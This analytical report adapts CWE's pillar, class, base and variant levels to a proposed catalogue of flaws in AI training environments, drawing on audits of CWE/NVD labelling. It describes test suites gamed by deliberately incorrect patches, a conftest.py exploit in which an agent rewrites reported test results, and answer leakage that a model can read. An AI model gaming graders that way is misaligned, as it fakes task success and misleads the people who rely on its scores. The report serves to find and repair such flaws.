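According to MITRE, version 5.0 lets an entry list its own dimensions, and lets the link between a child and its parent list the dimensions in which they differ. In sample data for testing the new format, MITRE (2026) split the pillar Improper Access Control into a type of behaviour, "Access Control", and a property of that behaviour, "Improper". Even a pillar can therefore have two recorded dimensions, as many classes do, and it is a pillar because no more general weakness is above it.

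For a catalogue of environment flaws, the dimensions on the links are probably more useful than the names of the levels. Someone compiling the catalogue who has to write down what a child entry adds to its parent will notice if it adds nothing. Christey found duplicates in a similar way. CWE-132 and CWE-170 both concerned a missing marker at the end of a piece of text, but they were in separate parts of the hierarchy. When the team arranged the entries by behaviour and resource, the two ended up together.

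### One branch from top to bottom

The fullest arrangement of CWE is the Research View, which contains every weakness and has ten pillars at the top. MITRE's *Research Concepts* describes the entries below them as weaknesses at varying levels of abstraction, and a branch need not have exactly one entry at each level. In the 4.x releases, one branch runs as follows:

- **Pillar:** CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime.
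- **Class:** CWE-668, Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere. Someone outside the intended group can reach a resource of any kind.
- **Base:** CWE-22, Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory. The program builds a file path from a user's input and fails to keep it inside the intended folder.
- **Base:** CWE-23, Relative Path Traversal. The input climbs out of the folder with sequences such as "..".
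- **Variant:** CWE-24, Path Traversal: '../filedir'. The sequence is "../" in particular.

This branch has five steps because one base sits under another. Others are shorter. In CWE-8, a programmer writing business software for the Java platform J2EE declares that other machines may reach an entity bean, a component that represents stored data. Christey made this mistake more general one part at a time, changing the behaviour to "specifies improper access" and the bean to "a resource". The result matched CWE-668, which put CWE-8, a variant, directly under a class. Christey took the missing step as a sign that somebody should probably write a base entry between them.

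The CWE team created its levels in this order, working up from the weaknesses it already had. It then looked for logical errors, such as a variant with a class beneath it or a base with no class above it. People compiling a catalogue of training-environment flaws could automate the same checks.

Clear dimensions also make gaps easier to find. In 2008 the class for improper access to indexable resources had only one child, covering memory buffers. Christey asked what else a program can index, and suggested sections of a file that a user reaches by supplying a position.

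### Which level a label should use

MITRE's rule is to label a vulnerability with a base or variant whenever possible, and with a class only if no base or variant is accurate. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) adds that pillars are rarely useful as labels, except perhaps for unusual or little-studied weaknesses.

Because the label must be accurate, an analyst should not guess at a more specific entry than the evidence supports. Suppose an analyst knows only that an outsider read a private file. CWE-22 is more specific than CWE-668, but the path handling may have been sound and the file's permissions wrong. The analyst should therefore use the class, CWE-668. When a thorough search finds no suitable entry, MITRE suggests that the catalogue may have a gap and invites the analyst to propose a new one.

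Base entries are preferable because, as Christey described them, they are abstract but detailed enough for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention from the description alone. From the description of CWE-22, for example, a tester would know to request files with ".." in their names, and a programmer would know to work out the final path and refuse it if it lies outside the folder. CWE-668 is too broad for a single test because it covers files as well as entity beans.

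Variants meet the standard too, but they can lead to too narrow a repair. A programmer who reads only about "../" might delete that sequence from the input and leave the program open to a full path that starts at the top of the disk. This is a reason to show the parent's advice in every variant entry.

Labels in practice are mostly at the base level. The table shows how the labels on the 25 top-ranked weaknesses divided, with the number of entries in brackets:

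| Level | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.45% (14) | 71.82% (15) |
| Class | 17.67% (9) | 13.08% (5) |
| Variant | 3.31% (1) | 7.14% (3) |
| Compound | 6.57% (1) | 6.18% (1) |
| Pillar | None | 1.79% (1) |

The compound entry is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. CWE treats it as a combination of several weaknesses, and MITRE considers it comparable to a base. The percentages cover 28,336 labels in 2025 and 19,796 in 2024, and exclude weaknesses outside the top 25.

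More careful labelling probably explains some of the drop in class labels and the rise in variants. Alec Summers of MITRE described the change to Help Net Security as a measurable shift towards entries that people can act on, though with some variation in quality. However, MITRE also changed its counting method in 2025 and stopped converting labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, a conversion that had moved many specific labels up to their parents. MITRE attributes at least part of the fall in classes to this, so the two columns are not a reliable measure of how much the labelling improved.

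The pillar in the 2025 list, CWE-284 (Improper Access Control), has 508 labels, which shows that people will use a very general entry even when advised against it. MITRE had not announced a 2026 list by 28 October 2026, so these are the latest figures.

### An audit of test suites

A common flaw makes it easiest to judge whether similar levels would work for environments, and incomplete tests are among the best documented. Rajan attacked test suites directly to find out how often they accept wrong code.

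The main sample was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that human developers had screened. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote incorrect patches intended to pass the existing tests. Rajan applied each patch in the task's own container and ran the project's tests. A task counted as hackable if at least one incorrect patch passed. After a first round of attempts, the model received the logs of its failures and tried twice more.

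One task was excluded because its reference solution could not be made to work. Of the other 49 tasks, 14 (about 29%) were hackable. The first round exposed nine and later rounds exposed five more, so the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. It also depends on the patches being wrong, since a change in behaviour is not always an error.

Rajan repeated the exercise on R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 coding environments built for training. With one attempt per task, 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result accepted an incorrect patch. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%, but the result shows that the flaw occurs in training environments as well as in benchmarks.

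To see whether the weak tests affected real scores, Rajan compared pass rates on hackable and other tasks across 134 public model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human developers rated equally difficult, the pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on the hackable ones. The published error range of 11.8 to 16.5 points probably understates the uncertainty, because all the models attempted the same 49 tasks and a different sample of tasks could give a different gap.

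The attempt to repair the tests is more instructive for a catalogue. Rajan chose eleven tasks with middling quality scores and had a model write extra tests to block the known exploits. A second model read the new tests and approved the repairs for ten of the eleven tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work, and the testing tool could not run the remaining one.

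Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test against the reference solution before the second model saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. With retries after a failure, the procedure repaired nine of the eleven tasks, compared with an estimated three without retries. The nine repairs still depend partly on the judging model, because the added step confirms only that a test accepts the reference solution, and the model decides whether the test would catch the exploit.

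### A ladder for one environment flaw

The ladder below adapts CWE's levels to the flaw that Rajan measured. It is a proposal, and the wording of the entries is new.

| Level | Entry | Dimension added |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Grader accepts work that does not meet the specification | Behaviour: accepting work wrongly |
| Class | Grader checks only part of the specification | Property: the checking is incomplete |
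| Base | Test suite does not exercise a required behaviour | Resource: the test suite |
| Variant | Test of a required behaviour cannot run in a parametrized pytest class | Technology: pytest, and with it the language Python |

The variant comes from the eighth test in Rajan's sample. The testing tool pytest can parametrize a class, which means running every test in it repeatedly with different input values. Each test must be written to receive those values. The generated test was not, and every class it could have gone in was parametrized, so pytest could not run it. This happened during a repair, not in a released environment. It would be a flaw in a released environment if the grader scored only the tests that ran, because the behaviour would go unchecked even though the file contained a test for it.

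A builder learns little from the pillar entry except that something is wrong with the grader. The class entry narrows the problem to missing checks, which excludes, for example, a grader that checks everything but relies on results the model can alter. The base entry is the first one specific enough to act on. The builder can write an incorrect solution that breaks one required behaviour and see whether it passes. If it does, the builder can add a test for that behaviour and confirm that the reference solution passes the new test.

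The choice of dimension affects which flaws are grouped together. The nine-line conftest.py exploit against SWE-bench also depends on pytest, but it would go in another branch. In that exploit, the tests may exercise all the required behaviour, but the agent changes their reported results. A catalogue arranged by testing tool would group the two flaws even though their repairs have nothing in common.

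Replacing one dimension can also suggest missing entries, as Christey did with indexable resources. If the resource is a judging model's marking scheme instead of a test suite, the base entry becomes "marking scheme omits a required criterion". A builder would look for that flaw by comparing the scheme with the task description and repair it by adding a criterion, so it deserves its own entry under the same class.

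The 65 failed tests belong under a different pillar, "grader rejects work that meets the specification". A catalogue with only the first pillar would record such a repair but not the damage.

### Where to stop dividing

CWE's definitions leave room for judgement about when to split an entry. Three tests seem useful for environment flaws. They are inferences from experience with CWE and the audit, and no source proposes them as a set.

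An entry should be specific enough for a reader to infer a check and a repair. This requirement is adapted from Christey's description of a base. Mistakes that share a check and a repair don't need separate entries. For example, the six generated tests that failed on reference solutions contained a variety of mistakes. One used the wrong style of import, another expected a function to decode text that it encodes, and a third supplied the same argument twice. Running the reference solution exposes all six, and the builder then rewrites or discards the test, so one entry, "test fails on a correct solution", is enough for all of them.

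The same reasoning helps with the "reference leakage" category in *Avalon-M1*, whose leaks a programmer would fix in three different places. In all three, the check is to search everything the agent can read for parts of the answer, and the repair is to remove them. One base entry with a separate field for location would let analysts count leaks by location without asking reviewers to choose between three near-identical entries.

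Labellers also need to tell an entry from its siblings using the evidence they usually have. Someone who sees only that an incorrect patch passed cannot tell whether a test was missing or pytest never ran it. The log of the test run would show which happened, so the variant is usable only if labellers routinely have that log. Rajan reports the hackable tasks by project rather than by the type of gap in the tests. A later analyst could count them as cases of a grader accepting bad work, but would have to re-examine the tasks to assign a more specific entry.

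The names also need to make the distinction clear. Christey found that some people chose CWE entries by name alone, picking vaguely named ones even when the precise description clearly did not match. "Weak tests" and "insufficient coverage" would therefore be poor names for sibling entries, however well they were defined. More entries also create more routes through the list, and Risk Based Prioritization, a guide to working with vulnerability data, quotes MITRE's warning that two people who follow different routes through a large set of categories may arrive at different labels.

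An entry is useful for tracking trends only if it has enough instances to count. *Terminal Wrench*, one of the larger public collections, has 331 hackable environments. If each had one flaw and a catalogue had 50 entries, the average entry would cover about 6.6 environments. The flaws would also be unevenly spread. If one entry accounted for half the environments, the other 49 would average between three and four.

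Counts of that size are weak evidence of change. If an entry had seven cases one year and twelve the next, chance could easily explain the difference. If the cases are independent, a doubling can be distinguished from chance only when the first count is at least about twelve. At twelve per entry, 331 environments could fill at most 27 entries, and only if the flaws were spread evenly. Environments from one developer often share code and therefore flaws, so the real limit is probably lower.

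CWE has far more data, but many of its entries still have few cases or none. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that the CVE records behind that year's list involved 571 different weaknesses. The catalogue had 944 around then, so roughly four in ten did not appear in the data. Some of those are hardware weaknesses, which are less common in CVE records.

A shortage of cases is not a good reason to leave a flaw out, though. PLOVER, the list from which CWE grew, was a useful start even though it averaged only about five examples per type. A builder would want to know about a rare flaw that could do serious damage or is easy to check for. The other two tests can therefore decide which entries exist, and the counting test should decide which of them appear in published statistics.

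By these standards, the pytest variant is not ready to be an entry. It implies a distinct check, comparing the tests in the file with the tests that ran, and reviewers who have a log can recognise it. But the audit contains only one example, which comes from a failed repair. For now, the variant would fit better as a note under the base entry, where builders who use pytest could still find it.

### Coarse and fine schemes

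Coarse schemes have advantages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* needed only six categories for the defects in its tasks, few enough for a reviewer to remember. *Avalon-M1* lists thirteen kinds of problem, and twelve of them average about 24 environments each, which is enough for rough comparisons. A scheme of this size is also quick to apply when a team has hundreds of environments to inspect before training starts.

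Top-level groups go wrong when compilers merge unrelated mistakes to keep the number of groups small. Christey discussed this danger in relation to Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, an older classification of coding errors with seven main groups and one extra. The CWE team did not adopt its principle of limiting the number of groups. For example, the team kept incorrect calculation and insufficiently random values as separate pillars. Both involve numbers, but merging them would have produced a group with a shared topic and no shared mistake. "Problems with tests" would be a similar group for environments. It would combine tests that accept bad work with tests that reject good work, and fixing one problem can cause the other.

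Fine labels have the advantage that an analyst can combine them later. Someone who counted missing tests and missing marking criteria separately can add the two counts, but someone who counted only incomplete checking would have to inspect every environment again to separate them. Combined totals are also unaffected by some labelling errors. If a reviewer confuses two categories with the same parent, the parent's total is still correct. Confusing categories from different branches makes the totals for those branches wrong, so the distinctions near the top of the hierarchy need the most care.

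Anyone who publishes counts of environment flaws should state whether a parent's total includes its children, since the choice can change which flaw appears most important. In the data for the 2025 Top 25, CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, had 219 CVE records of its own, and one of its children, CWE-250, had 88. With all its children included, CWE-269 would have had 633, which MITRE thinks would probably have kept it in the Top 25.

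Fine labels take reviewers more time to assign, even if nobody ever uses the extra detail. A reasonable compromise would be to write most entries at the base level and let reviewers use the class above when the evidence does not support anything more specific. The pillars would serve only to organise the list. The present evidence suggests roughly twenty to thirty base entries, but this range rests mainly on the *Terminal Wrench* calculation and could change quickly if developers published more cases.

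The compilers can split an entry later without changing earlier records. If reviewers collected several more cases of tests that pytest never ran, the compilers could turn the note into a variant with its own number and leave the base entry's number and meaning unchanged. Old labels would still be correct, only less specific than new ones. Merging two entries is harder because it means retiring a number that people have already used in their records. This is a reason to begin with slightly too few entries, provided that the records include enough of the original evidence for each flaw instance that someone could relabel it.

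## How consistently CWE labels are assigned

Relabelling old records on a large scale is possible when the original evidence is public. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the NVD's CWE labels for 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026 with the evidence in their descriptions, advisories and code fixes. About half of the labels matched the entry their system chose. Only a few per cent contradicted the evidence, and many of the other mismatches were broader than necessary or described the same problem from a different angle.

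### How the audit works

A program that has learned from NVD's labels is a poor tool for checking them, because it will have learned the same mistakes. Nong and colleagues therefore built their system, CWEAgent, from CWE's own definitions. It works in four steps:

- A language model rewrites each of the 842 entries that MITRE allows as labels into a common format with eight fields. They include the root cause, the conditions that trigger it, the security property that it breaks and the neighbouring weaknesses that the entry does not cover. For an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for some data, the last field excludes out-of-bounds reads.
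- For each vulnerability, a second model reads the description, the advisory, the fix and the affected code. It fills in the same eight fields and notes the evidence for each.
- The system compares the vulnerability with the entries field by field, discards most of them and scores the rest from 0 to 100. If the result is uncertain, it looks for specific missing evidence, in up to three rounds.
- If the chosen entry differs from NVD's label, a model from another developer, called the arbitrator, decides what kind of disagreement it is.

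The system does not see the existing label until the last step. The audit has four grades for a label, and a fifth outcome for the system's own mistakes:

| Outcome | Records | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7,732 | 49.70% | NVD and CWEAgent have the same entry |
| Overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% | Both entries fit, usually because one is broader, narrower or closely related |
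| Defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% | NVD's label fits under another reasonable reading |
| Contradicts the evidence | 564 | 3.63% | No reasonable reading supports NVD's label |
| Instrument error | 2,380 | 15.30% | NVD's label is right and CWEAgent is wrong |

By the audit's grading, NVD's label was acceptable in every row except the fourth, or about 96% of the records, so the 49.70% is not NVD's accuracy. Two members of the team then read all 564 records in the fourth row. They confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of all records, and judged the other 130 labels defensible.

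The grading is lenient about labels that name the impact instead of the root cause. When CWEAgent named the cause and a label names the impact, the arbitrator can grade the label as a defensible alternative or a confirmed error, depending on how well they think it fits. Naming a consequence is already the most common kind of confirmed error, and a reviewer who applied MITRE's rule strictly would probably find more than 434 errors in total.

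### How far to trust the instrument

Nong and colleagues tested CWEAgent on 100 vulnerabilities with known labels, and it chose the right entry for 85. A single prompt to Claude 4.6 Opus, with the same initial sources, got 74 right, and a single prompt to GPT-5.4-mini got 46. CWEAgent also uses GPT-5.4-mini to read the evidence and score the entries, so the improvement from 46 to 85 came from the procedure and the extra evidence it gathered. Counting overlaps and defensible alternatives as correct raised the three scores to 92, 83 and 59. Newer models would probably do better.

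The test was easier than the real task because the team kept only vulnerabilities for which two members agreed that NVD's label was clearly right, which left few borderline cases. CWEAgent's error rate was 8% on the test, after allowing for ambiguity, and about twice that on the full set.

In a separate test, also of 100 cases, the arbitrator got 90 right. It caught 84% of the known bad labels, so it probably missed some in the full set too. It also examined only disagreements, so a mistake that CWEAgent and NVD both made counts as an exact match. The 2.8% figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the true rate. The figure applies only to open-source software with a public fix, and nobody can repeat the audit for products whose code is secret.

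The claim that labelling is getting worse is less well supported than the main finding. Labels that contradict the evidence rose from 1.6% of the records for 2017 and 2018 to 3.5% for 2024 to 2026. However, the worst year was 2019, at 6.06%, and the share did not rise steadily after that. Nong and colleagues also point to a fall in the combined share of exact, overlapping and alternative labels, from 86–88% in the first two years to 78–81% recently. In their yearly figures, most of that fall comes from mistakes by CWEAgent, which may only mean that recent vulnerabilities are harder for it to classify.

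### Why some entries rarely match

The results vary greatly between weaknesses. In this selection, "acceptable" combines exact matches, overlaps and defensible alternatives:

| NVD's label | Exact | Acceptable | Instrument error | Contradicts evidence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 89.07% | 93.26% | 5.07% | 1.52% | 2,506 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 83.90% | 90.02% | 7.03% | 2.95% | 441 |
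| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 47.09% | 88.08% | 5.81% | 6.10% | 344 |
| CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | 44.28% | 79.60% | 7.96% | 11.94% | 201 |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 26.40% | 58.00% | 39.60% | 1.20% | 250 |
| CWE-416, use after free | 21.81% | 93.29% | 3.36% | 3.36% | 298 |
| CWE-20, improper input validation | 0.00% | 65.29% | 30.80% | 2.60% | 461 |

CWE-20 scores zero because CWEAgent chooses only from entries that MITRE allows as labels, and MITRE discourages this broad entry, so a match is impossible. The same is true of CWE-200, CWE-284 and CWE-400. These labels are usually correct but too broad. Discouraged or prohibited entries appear on 2,536 of the records, about 16%. If none of those records also has a permitted label, the exact-match rate for the rest is about 59%.

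The low exact score for use after free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, has a different explanation. Nong and colleagues attribute the score to several valid levels of detail, but MITRE's *CWE-416* lists no more specific entries beneath it. The page does mark the weakness as "resultant", because some other error must already have happened. For example, two parts of a program may run in an unexpected order, so that one frees the memory while the other still needs it. CWEAgent looks for the root cause, so it may often have chosen the earlier error. The arbitrator would then accept both labels, which would explain why the table shows few exact matches but rates 93.29% as acceptable. This is an inference, since the published tables do not show which entries CWEAgent preferred.

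The low score for incorrect authorization mostly reflects CWEAgent's errors. In 39.60% of those records, NVD's label was right and CWEAgent's was wrong, while only 1.20% of NVD's labels contradicted the evidence. Whether someone should have permission to do something depends on what the product's owner intended, which may not be clear from the code. Environment flaws that depend on the intended task may be hard for an automated labeller for the same reason.

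Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) has the highest rate of contradicted labels in the table. The wording of AddressSanitizer, a common testing tool, may contribute. It reports a "heap-buffer-overflow" whether the program was reading or writing, but CWE-122 is a kind of out-of-bounds write, so someone who copies the tool's phrase into a label can mislabel a read as a write.

Across 19 groups of related weaknesses, the exact-match rate ranges from 18% to 82%, while the share of contradicted labels stays between about 2% and 6%. Most of the apparent differences between projects and programming languages come from this variation between groups. For example, PHP records have more exact matches than C and C++ records because more of them concern well-known web weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities do not get better labels, with an exact-match rate of 49.09% for critical ones and 50.30% for those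 of medium severity.

Nong and colleagues consider the organisation behind a label the best available sign of its quality, and report that exact-match rates differ by about 70 percentage points between organisations. The 15 organisations in their table range less widely, from 39.20% for Red Hat to 83.54% for the WordPress security company Wordfence. The two largest, GitHub and MITRE, score 45.85% and 48.57%. WordPress vulnerabilities often involve cross-site scripting, which almost everyone labels well, so Wordfence may owe its score partly to the kind of vulnerability it handles. Nong and colleagues adjust for this when they compare projects and languages, but not when they compare CNAs. They also group records by the CNA that published them, although NVD analysts supplied some of the labels.

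### A nonce reused, and a label for the result

The most common error, found in 23.1% of the confirmed cases, is a label that names a consequence instead of the root cause. CVE-2026-26014, a vulnerability in the network encryption library Pion DTLS, is an example. The library encrypts each message using a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. The affected versions picked nonces at random, so repeats were possible. An attacker who finds a repeat can work out the authentication key and forge messages.

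CWE-323, "Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption", covers exactly this mistake. GitHub, the CNA, instead chose CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", which describes what happens to the key. It did so even though the description in the CVE record, MITRE's *Pion DTLS uses random nonce generation with AES GCM ciphers* (2026), mentions "the reuse of a nonce in a session".

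Other organisations reached different conclusions from the same description. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026) gives CWE-323, the same answer as the audit. NVD's *CVE-2026-26014 Detail* shows CWE-200 from GitHub alongside "Insufficient Information" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD. The label attributed to the NVD in the audit therefore came from GitHub. The audit measures the labels that users find in the NVD, whoever supplied them, so its results are not a score for NVD's own analysts.

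MITRE warns against this use of the label in its *CWE-200* entry, noting that people commonly describe any loss of confidentiality as an information exposure, although such a loss can result from dozens of different weaknesses. The entry is meant for mistakes in how a product deliberately stores, sends or cleans sensitive information. A researcher who searched for CWE-323 to collect cases of nonce reuse would miss Pion DTLS, and a count of information-handling mistakes would wrongly include it.

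### The other five patterns

In 21.3% of the confirmed errors, the label is a sibling of the correct one, in the same family of weaknesses. For example, CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, is labelled as an out-of-bounds write. Its description mentions only a heap buffer overflow, but the testing tool's output and the fix both show an out-of-bounds read. The fix adds a missing marker at the end of a line so that the program stops reading there. NVD's simplified list of weaknesses may make this mistake more likely, because it has no entry for heap-based overflows and maps them to out-of-bounds write.

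In another 19.5%, the label names the wrong kind of injection. Injection happens when a program passes untrusted input to something that interprets it as instructions, and the label should identify the interpreter. In CVE-2026-28211, the program would run Python code contained in a malicious log file. The label, CWE-943, is for database queries, but no database was involved.

Mix-ups about identity and access make up 15.3%. The program in CVE-2024-25618 let people log in through an outside service, then wrongly linked them to any existing account based only on a matching email address. NIST labelled this "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", but the outside service did authenticate them. The CNA's label, "Improper Authentication", fits better, and both labels are on the record.

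A further 10.3% use an entry that MITRE discourages or prohibits and that is also in the wrong part of the catalogue. For example, CVE-2023-0565, in the server management program Froxlor, has the label "Business Logic Errors", and its description only repeats that name. The fix adds a check that the user's chosen language is on the list of available languages, so the mistake was in validating input.

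Finally, 7.8% are records that have accumulated several labels, at least one of them unsupported. NVD added command injection to CVE-2024-25639, which already had two correct labels for cross-site scripting, and nobody removed it. CVE-2024-42477 was published with the correct label, out-of-bounds read. Three days later an analyst added "memory leak", a term for memory that a program never releases. The flaw let an attacker read memory, which is also called a leak, and this may explain the mistake. MITRE avoids the word "leak" in CWE because of this double meaning.

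The few remaining errors involve file and path handling. The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so small differences between them are not important.

### What the errors mean for correction rules

A short table of corrections would not repair most of the errors in old records, because labellers rarely made the same swap twice. The 434 confirmed errors involve 384 different corrections from one entry to another, and 94.8% of those corrections occur only once. The other 20 corrections cover 70 errors, so even a perfect rule for each would repair only 16% of the total. A larger sample would contain more repeats, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

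Rules based on the label alone would also introduce errors into correct records. The most frequent correction replaces out-of-bounds write with out-of-bounds read. NVD used the write label on 344 records, and the audit found that about 21 of those contradicted the evidence. A rule that changed all 344 would fix at most about 21 and mislabel most of the rest. Changing only the wrong labels would require examining the evidence again to see whether each program was reading or writing.

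Combining specific entries into broader groups would not remove most of the errors either, because in 80.5% of cases the correct entry and the assigned one belong to different groups in CWE's arrangement for software developers.

### Other measures of agreement

NVD compares its CWE labels with those assigned by CNAs and publishes the results. An NVD analyst chooses a label using the public description and links, and a second, usually more experienced, analyst checks it. According to NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, an automatic process then compares NVD's labels with the CNA's for that CNA's latest 40 records. A CNA label that is more specific than NVD's counts as a match, because NVD uses only part of the CWE list. NVD leaves out records for which its analysts found too little information.

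NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports that labels from the security company VulnCheck matched NVD's in 25 of 42 cases, or 59.5%. The two labels were identical in 17 of the matches, and VulnCheck's was more specific in the other eight. The stated reason for 13 of the 17 mismatches is that a more specific entry was available. For three others, it is that NVD found more weaknesses than VulnCheck had listed, and the remaining one has no stated reason.

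The reasons given for mismatches don't reliably show what went wrong. In one mismatch marked "more specific", VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting and NVD chose cross-site request forgery, which is a separate weakness. Another looks like a typing error, since VulnCheck gave CWE-1282 (hardware memory) and NVD gave CWE-1284 (quantities in input).

These scores show how often a CNA agrees with NVD, but not which is right. For the email-linking flaw, the CNA would lose a point even though its label is better. The samples are also small. If VulnCheck's 42 labels were a random sample, its long-run agreement rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 73%. NVD's *CWE Statistics for Black Lantern Security as of 02/18/2026* (2026) reports 100% agreement based on a single label.

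NVD will also offer fewer comparisons. NIST announced in April 2026 that it would no longer try to analyse every CVE record. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that analysts will skip records NVD published before 1 March 2026, though users can ask for exceptions. The Pion DTLS record dates from February, so its CWE-200 label may well stay.

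*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr, 2024) compared NVD's labels with Red Hat's and found more disagreement. The two organisations had assigned different CWE entries to 44.3% of the vulnerabilities that both had labelled. A difference does not necessarily mean that either label is wrong. In the paper's example, CVE-2023-38545, NVD chose out-of-bounds write and Red Hat chose CWE-119, a broader entry for memory errors that includes it. By the audit's criteria, this would probably count as an overlap. The two may also have good reasons to differ, because Red Hat considers only how a vulnerability affects its own products, whereas NVD considers all affected products. Red Hat had no label for 42.33% of the vulnerabilities in its database, so the comparison excludes them.

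For the 2025 Top 25 list, MITRE scanned 39,080 records and selected about 24% of them (9,468) for review. It chose records whose labels were very general or often misused, and records whose labels differed from the one suggested by keywords in the description. MITRE sent the selected records to 281 CNAs, and 170 of them responded, providing answers on 2,459 of the selected records (26%).

Neither percentage is an error rate, because MITRE deliberately selected suspicious records and counts corrections and confirmations together, so a reader cannot tell how many labels changed. The CNAs that replied may also be the more careful ones. The screening could have missed wrong labels that match the description's wording. For example, a keyword search for "heap buffer overflow" would not have flagged the Vim label. The design's strength is that the people answering know the product. The low response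 suggests that a catalogue's maintainers cannot count on contributors to return to old records.

None of these sources measures how often two people choose the same entry given the same evidence. Nong and colleagues asked three people with security knowledge to label vulnerabilities, but they report only the times (the median was 4.2 minutes), not how often the three agreed. Members of the team did agree closely, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.87, when they independently judged whether an existing label was wrong, but that is easier than choosing one of 842 entries.

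### Which problems belong to the catalogue

The CWE programme accepts that some of the difficulty comes from its own catalogue. In an April 2025 talk summarised in MITRE's *CWE Videos*, CWE's technical lead, Steve Christey Coley, discussed the programme's most important problems, including conflicting terminology, the way CWE organises its entries, gaps that are difficult to classify, and content that users may not recognise. He also discussed "real-world limitations" on labelling and the tension between improving entries carefully and changing them quickly. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show which of these problems causes the most errors.

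Nong and colleagues go further and attribute all six patterns to how CWE relates its entries, though they decline to say why anyone chose a particular label. Their examples suggest that other causes also contribute.

Some of the errors do come from the catalogue or its vocabulary. Alec Summers of MITRE told Help Net Security that "authentication" and "authorization" have no universally accepted definitions and are often confused, which fits the mix-ups about identity and access. The missing entry in NVD's simplified list is another such problem. CWE 5.0 addresses some of the catalogue's problems by adding a way to record that two entries overlap and by renaming categories "groupings", because people had long confused them with classes. MITRE describes overlapping entries as uncommon. The audit found overlap in a quarter of its records, but it uses the word more loosely and includes pairs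 that CWE already treats as parent and child.

Other cases arose because the descriptions gave too little information. Nobody could have known from Vim's description that the program was reading rather than writing, or from Froxlor's that a check was missing. A link to the fix and an instruction to read it might have helped, but better CWE definitions would not have.

Habits and procedures explain the remaining errors. The Pion DTLS description stated the cause, CWE had a precise entry for it, and MITRE had already warned about the broad one. For the unsupported command-injection label, the correct labels were already on the record, but the process did not require anyone to reconcile them. The audit does not count errors by cause, so the relative importance of these three explanations is unknown.

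### What would recur for environment flaws

Labels would almost certainly overlap in a catalogue of training-environment flaws too. The nine-line file that defeats SWE-bench already has two correct explanations, and the audit suggests that such disagreements could be far more common than errors. Compilers should therefore expect low exact agreement between reviewers at first, and should record whether the labels were compatible before concluding that reviewers had made mistakes.

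Reviewers could easily apply an entry for leaked answers too broadly, as happens with CWE-200. A model might obtain the answer because a builder left it in a folder, because the environment allowed internet access, or because a flaw elsewhere let the model read the grader's memory, and reviewers could describe all three as leakage. The entry would be more useful if it covered only the mistake of placing the answer where the model can normally read it, with the other cases listed under entries for their own causes.

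Thin evidence should be less of a problem for builders, who have the grader's code and can run it. They can also test a diagnosis by changing one thing and repeating the task, as Thaman did by making the grader's index inaccessible. Outside reviewers of a private environment would have much less evidence. With only a transcript or a paragraph in a paper, they would be working from the equivalent of a CVE description.

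The same labelling habits would probably carry over to a catalogue of training-environment flaws, including among language models, which are likely to do much of the labelling. Summers warned that models trained on vague or incorrect labels reproduce them faster and on a larger scale, and that they sometimes guess the weakness from its impact, as inexperienced people do. The results for GPT-5.4-mini are a reason to make a model gather evidence and compare entries one by one before it answers. Human checks would still be needed, because even with that procedure GPT-5.4-mini was wrong on 15 of 100 fairly clear cases.

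The errors might be less scattered in a smaller catalogue, though. With 842 entries there are about 708,000 ways to mistake one for another, but with 30 there are only 870. A few confusions might then account for a large share of the mistakes, and the compilers could deal with each by rewriting the two definitions. To find out, they would need to keep every original label after it was corrected, with a record of who chose it and on what evidence.

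## Recording a flaw that fits several entries

A catalogue with 30 entries has fewer labels for reviewers to confuse than CWE does, but a single flaw could still fit two of them. This can happen for several reasons, and a list of labels alone does not show which reason applies.

Reviewers should first check that they are looking at one flaw. An environment with a leaked answer and an unrelated broken web page has two flaws, and each needs its own record. If one flaw still seems to fit two entries, the explanation is usually among these five:

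| Why both entries fit | Example from software | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| One entry contains the other | A heap-based buffer overflow is a kind of out-of-bounds write | The narrower entry only |
| One flaw causes the other | A wrong calculation leads to a buffer overflow | The cause, with a link to the effect |
| The harm requires both flaws at once | Symlink following needs a predictable file name and loose permissions | Both, linked as joint conditions |
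| The definitions overlap | "Insecure temporary file" and "improper link following" | One entry, chosen by a published rule |
| The evidence is too thin | "Improper access control", with no further detail | A broader entry, or a list of candidates |

The division and the advice in the last column are inferences from CWE's practice. The compilers can record once, for everybody, which entries contain or overlap each other, because that depends only on the entries. Whether one flaw caused another depends on the particular environment, so only someone who has examined that environment can record it.

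### Entries inside other entries

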